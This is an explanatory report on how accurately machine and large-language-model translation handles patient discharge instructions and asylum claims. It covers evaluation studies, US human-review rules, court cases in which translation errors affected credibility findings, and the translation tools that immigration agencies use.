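The newest models have produced the most favorable results. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on translating 22 patient leaflets into eight languages, including two it classed as low-resource, Tagalog and Haitian Creole.

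The main test was a back-translation check. A model translates an English leaflet into, for example, Haitian Creole. In a separate session, the model translates the result back into English without seeing the original. An encoder called LaBSE then scores how similar the two English texts are, with 1 as the maximum. The method doesn't require anyone who reads Haitian Creole, so it is cheap and easy to extend to languages with few qualified raters.

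Low-resource languages averaged 0.948 and high-resource languages 0.952, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that a nonsignificant result does not show that the two groups are equal, but the gap of 0.004 is far below the 0.05 they treat as meaningful. Because a model might recover the intended meaning from its own mistranslations, they repeated the check with a different model doing the back-translation, and the scores hardly changed.

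Using a different model for the back-translation doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that translating into English is the easier direction. Any strong model can work out what a clumsy Haitian Creole sentence was supposed to mean and return clean English, so the back-translation can read well even though the patient receives only the clumsy sentence.

The check may also favor literal translations, which return closer to the original wording. When the models translated the professional translations back into English, the results scored only 0.92 to 0.94, below the language models' own average of about 0.95. The models may have outperformed the professionals, but a bias toward literal translation seems more likely, because a good translator rephrases. Similarity scores can also fail to reflect a wrong dose or a lost "not", as Anyaegbuna and colleagues note.

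A direct comparison with the professional translations did show a gap. High-resource languages averaged 0.879 on COMET, the learned quality score, and low-resource languages averaged 0.837, a highly significant difference. COMET's own bias between languages may explain some of the gap, but it still casts doubt on the claim that the models now serve both groups equally well.

The 22 leaflets came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Cancer Society, which publish them online, and all had already been professionally translated into all eight languages. The models may therefore have seen them in training. Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences to test for memorization and found no significant change in 83% of the combinations of model and language, which is only partial evidence against memorization. Hospitals also have the least need to machine-translate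 leaflets like these, because professional translations already exist.

Machine translation of discharge instructions has plausibly improved since 2024. That year, according to Anyaegbuna and colleagues, a study by Brewster's group found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically significant errors when translating children's discharge instructions into Haitian Creole than into Spanish or Portuguese. Tencent's tests of this year's leading models suggest a much smaller gap in general text. But Anyaegbuna and colleagues used no human raters and did not include Armenian or Somali, where the hospital studies found the worst results. None of the human-rated studies described here tested a language model newer than GPT-4o, so they provide no direct evidence of how well a current model would translate a hospital's instructions into Somali.

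### From errors on paper to harm

These studies all rated texts, and none tracked whether patients took the wrong dose, missed an appointment or came back sicker. A severity score is only an estimate, because the actual effect of an error depends on the circumstances. An interpreter may already have explained the instructions aloud, a relative may read the English copy, or the patient may notice that something is wrong. Patients can spot an absurd mistranslation like "missile" more easily than a fluent sentence that reverses the doctor's meaning, so if newer models write more naturally, their remaining errors may be harder for patients to catch.

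The harm from a bad translation also has to be compared with the alternative, which is often instructions in English. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. In a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2019), Elaine Khoong recalled a patient who had hurt their neck and went home from emergency care with a neck brace, unaware that they were supposed to wear it. The patient later came back with the brace and the English instructions, and asked what the instructions said. Khoong thought having no written translation would be worse than having a machine translation.

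As a third option, Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text, having an interpreter go through it aloud, and asking the patient to repeat it back. This avoids machine errors but leaves a patient who can't read English with nothing to consult at home. Khoong and colleagues would add the machine translation to the English page, with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

### The US rule on human review

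US regulations already require human review of most machine-translated discharge instructions. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health care, and its protection for national origin extends to people with limited English. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that Section 1557 covers virtually every organization in the health system. Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one of these conditions. The rule doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a hurried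 one may satisfy it.

The review requirement appears to remain in force despite later legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections the ruling did not affect, including those for national origin. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the requirement on July 20, 2026.

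Three days later, HHS ended liability for unintentional discrimination under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law that covers federally funded programs. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. A hospital that hands out a bad translation seldom means to discriminate, so Section 1557 now protects patients better than Title VI does.

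The review requirement is hardest to meet for the languages that machines translate worst, because qualified translators for those languages may also be scarce. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that the requirement may inadvertently limit access for speakers of those languages, though they accept that their data cannot justify relaxing it. Demand for machine translation is growing. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which 57% of physicians were using AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year. They also quote an October 2024 HHS letter that allows a hospital in "exigent circumstances" to use a machine translation first and have a qualified translator check it as soon as practicable. If the check takes several days, as it usually does, the patient may follow the uncorrected instructions before it is finished.

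## Translation errors in asylum and immigration cases

No researcher appears to have compared human and machine translations of asylum claims the way Martos and colleagues did for discharge instructions. Most of the evidence is individual cases, mostly reported by people who translate for asylum seekers. Court decisions and government documents help show how much an error can matter and which tools officials use.

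### Where machine translation enters a claim

The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, points out that asylum seekers in the United States must complete the application entirely in English. Those without a lawyer or a bilingual friend may have only a translation app to help them. Supporting letters and police reports need translating too. Border agents may have questioned the applicant before the application is filled out, and detention staff may have to explain forms and deadlines to people who share no language with them.

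Officials also use software to read what applicants have written elsewhere, and applicants cannot correct translations they never see. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) cites a 2019 ProPublica report that US Citizenship and Immigration Services had told officers to vet applicants' social media accounts with Google Translate. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, uses similar tools to translate emails and the contents of phones.

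In 2023, Britain's Home Office sent thousands of asylum seekers a questionnaire that they had to answer in English, which gave those who could not write English a strong reason to use a translation app. Machine translation is also used to prepare evidence. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an October 2026 tribunal decision about a man who said he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. A witness's letter supporting him ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format", and the judge suspected that a chatbot had been used. The witness first said that his daughter had translated the letter. He later explained that he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it and asked her to compare the two versions. The man's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the offer. No one argued that the translation weakened the evidence, so the judge did not have to decide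 whether it did.

### Why small errors can matter

Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, a US judge can find an applicant not credible because their written and spoken accounts differ. The provision, 8 U.S.C. § 1158(b)(1)(B)(iii), quoted in *Raju v. Garland*, covers statements "whenever made and whether or not under oath", and the inconsistency does not have to go "to the heart of the applicant's claim". Judges must also consider the circumstances in which each statement was made, so if someone notices a translation error, the applicant can argue that it caused the inconsistency.

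In *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld an immigration judge's decision to deny asylum because of a discrepancy in dates. A border agent had written down that Dharwinder Singh left his village in India in April 2013, but Singh later testified that political rivals attacked him in India that August and November. The court ruled that immigration judges no longer have to work through a fixed list of reliability factors before they rely on a border interview. Singh said he had lied to the agent on his smuggler's advice, and he did not blame a translation. But if an app had mistranslated the month in that interview, the record would have contained the same kind of contradiction.

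Appeals courts do not accept every discrepancy as a reason to disbelieve an applicant. The Eleventh Circuit overturned a credibility finding against a man named Serra, who said that Cuban police had beaten him. He had listed ten countries on his route to the United States but later testified to "about 11 or 12", and he gave inconsistent answers about whether he passed a kidney stone on the day of the beating or several days later. The immigration judge and the Board of Immigration Appeals had both ruled against him.

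Using a translation app can count against people even when its translations are correct. *The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025), a law review article by a former Texas appeals judge, describes two Canadian cases from 2017 and 2018 about whether a marriage was genuine. In one, the decision-maker took a couple's use of machine translation as a sign that they could not really communicate. In the other, the decision-maker took it as a sign that the applicant had made too little effort to learn English.

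### The Pashto speaker's statement

The best-known case involves a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, which translates for migrants and asylum seekers, described it to Rest of World. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A US judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. Mirkhail reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement.

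Pashto is a low-resource language, which makes errors more likely, and this error was also unusually hard to detect. To take an invented example, "we hid in the cellar" is just as natural in English as "I hid in the cellar", so a lawyer or judge reading it would have no reason to suspect the software. Finding the mistake required someone who could read Pashto and had the original.

Rest of World does not report who ran the tool, which tool it was or how the case ended. The only information about the outcome comes from Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, which lists the case among several that it says succeeded only because Respond's translators stepped in. It also mentions an asylum seeker who won after an earlier denial that it blames on the government's machine translation. If that was the same woman, the government ran the tool, but Respond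 does not connect the two cases.

Some details differ between versions. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator described what sounds like the same case, but said the language was Dari and the case was recent. There may have been two cases, but it seems more likely that there was one and its details changed in the retelling, since the program was about Rest of World's investigation. Browning repeats the Dari version.

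### Other accounts from 2023

The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, produced by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, gives more examples, including wrong time frames, mixed-up pronouns and names that apps had translated as months. This could happen in Dari, where Asad is both a man's name and a month in the Afghan calendar. Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, said the group had "countless examples" of such errors. In another case, Koren said, a translation app kept breaking down and a woman's lawyers ran out of time, so they missed a crucial detail in her account of domestic abuse.

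The article also includes an interview with a Brazilian man, under the pseudonym Carlos, who had fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California. Carlos cannot read, so he filled in his asylum papers by speaking Portuguese into a tablet, and an app translated the recording. Samara Zuza, a Respond translator who worked with him later, said the form gave the wrong city and state and that some sentences were reversed. Browning, relying on The Guardian's coverage, reports that the app translated the city name Belo Horizonte as "beautiful horizon". Zuza thinks the errors led officials to reject his first attempts to get released. Carlos was not deported. He left detention in May 2020 and was applying for US residency in 2023.

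Portuguese has plenty of parallel text, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors in Carlos's case. The app had to recognize his speech before it could translate it, and according to Browning it could not handle his regional dialect. He also had no way to check what it wrote. Respond describes a Spanish case in which a survivor of domestic violence wrote of abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial term for "my father". The software translated it as "my boss", and the applicant was at first refused asylum. A human translator who was unsure could have asked what the phrase meant.

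The only percentage in these accounts is weak evidence and is not based on a published count. Koren told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that one of Respond's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had handled. Earlier that year, though, Rest of World had quoted Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, predicting that at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications would be incorrect if organizations relied on machines. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* also presents the figure as a prediction. Yaseen is probably the translator Koren meant, and the prediction may have turned into an estimate of past cases as people repeated it.

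Most of these accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, which knows the cases first-hand but has an interest in the subject. It refuses to use machine translation, says the technology puts translators out of work, and reports having created work for 437 translators and interpreters. At least one of its later accounts differs from the news story it cites. In October 2025 a judge in San Francisco told a Mandarin speaker that ICE would arrest him when he left the courtroom. Respond's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* says the judge used machine translation to tell him this. The cited story, from the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2025), says the judge spoke through a "virtual interpreter", which could well mean a person on a video link. Volunteers did use Google Translate at that hearing, to collect details for a petition against the arrest.

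Multilingual Connections, a translation company that uses machine translation with human review, tested it on extracts from law enforcement interviews. Its production director told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that much of the output was "nonsense". A Google spokesperson responded to the criticism, saying that Google Translate was free and went through strict quality controls in each of its 133 languages.

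### What US agencies use

According to an ICE fact sheet (2025), the agency spent $4.5 million on interpretation, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, and its deportation staff can get help in 135 languages. Detention facilities must use bilingual staff or professional language services, but Carlos said he had been unable to communicate with officials for months.

Agencies also use translation software. In 2024, an official told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that border agents used Google Translate to speak with people entering and leaving the country. Customs and Border Protection has its own app, CBP Translate, which Browning describes as limited to English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. A Respond official gave PBS News Hour the same list for a different app, CBP One, so Browning's list may belong to that app instead.

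ICE developed a tool with Microsoft Azure that translates conversations in real time. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, at first decided that the tool did not affect people's rights, partly because staff would not use it alone for vital materials. Just Security objected that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines. DHS now classes it as high-impact, a category for systems that can be a principal basis for decisions with legal effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them for harm and provide a way to appeal. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the tool had been in use since June 2025, about a year before it appeared in the public inventory. A policy expert at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that ICE uses it in immigration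 interviews. The Seattle hospital study tested a translator from the same company, but its error rates for written medical instructions do not measure how well ICE's tool handles speech.

In December, DHS (2025) asked companies whether they could supply ICE with a translation app for phones. ICE wanted 25 languages, offline use and an accuracy of at least 85%. If that meant 85% of sentences, and errors occurred independently, the chance of getting through a 20-sentence interview without a mistake would be

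0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The app was also not to record or store conversations. This protects privacy, but it would make it hard to establish later whether the applicant or the app had produced a contradictory answer. The request was market research, not a purchase.

### Rules on translation and language access

US immigration rules require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, along with a translator's signed statement that the translation is accurate and that the translator is competent. A person must sign this statement even if software produced the translation, but they may do so without checking it carefully. If someone dictates an application into a translation app, there may be no written original to check against.

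In June 2023 David Neal, then director of the immigration courts, wrote in guidance to judges on language access that services like Google Translate were "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or statements under penalty of perjury. He wrote that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings, but the guidance did not ban such translations.

The guidance lasted until February 2025, when the acting director withdrew all of it in *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (Owen, 2025). Owen objected to its "paternalistic and patronizing tone" and to instructions that judges gather evidence outside court about detention facilities, but said the courts remained committed to professional interpretation in appropriate cases. The new memo does not mention translation software, so nothing replaced the earlier warning. Browning's article still quotes the warning without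 noting the cancellation. In March 2025, an executive order by President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had required federal agencies to plan for people with limited English. The new order did not require agencies to stop offering language services.

### Why people use it anyway

Without an app, people often wait a long time for an interpreter. Mission Local (2025) reported that in August 2025 a San Francisco immigration judge could not find a phone interpreter for a Guatemalan woman who spoke Mam, a Mayan language, and very little Spanish. The judge asked her to return in October. A similar delay could keep someone in detention for two more months. Machine translation is unlikely to solve this problem soon, because languages with few available interpreters often also have little parallel text to train on.

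Demand for translation has also grown faster than organizations can easily meet. Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as the year before. At asylum interviews outside court, applicants generally have to bring their own interpreter, which can be expensive. The ACLU and 52 other organizations petitioned the government for new regulations on interpreters at these interviews (ACLU, 2024).

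Human interpreters can also fail by summarizing, misunderstanding a dialect or lacking the right vocabulary. The ACLU of Florida says that asylum seekers often feel pressured to be interviewed in a more common language that they do not speak well enough to explain sensitive details. Professional translators also made serious errors in the Seattle hospital study. Inconsistencies in a human-translated claim therefore do not always come from the applicant, and a machine-translated claim might still have had errors if a person had translated it. However, a good interpreter has the advantage of being able to ask when something is unclear.

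### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often machine translation contributes to a wrong asylum decision. An Associated Press article carried by PBS explains that immigration hearings are often closed and the public cannot see transcripts. An error is usually found only if someone who knows both languages compares the translation with the original, so many errors may go unnoticed. However, the cases that become public are likely to be among the worst, and translations that caused no trouble receive no attention.

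Comparing denial rates would not settle the matter either, because applicants who depend on apps are probably more likely to be in detention or without a lawyer, and both could hurt their chances regardless of translation quality. A fair test would need similar claims that differed only in who or what translated them. Most of the known errors date from 2023 or earlier, and current language models would probably avoid some of them. But the hospital studies and general translation tests do not show how well these models handle a frightened person's account in Pashto.

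Agencies could at least check a sample of translations. The UK's Home Office does this for its AI summaries of asylum cases, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The error rate in that sample was higher than in the pilot.
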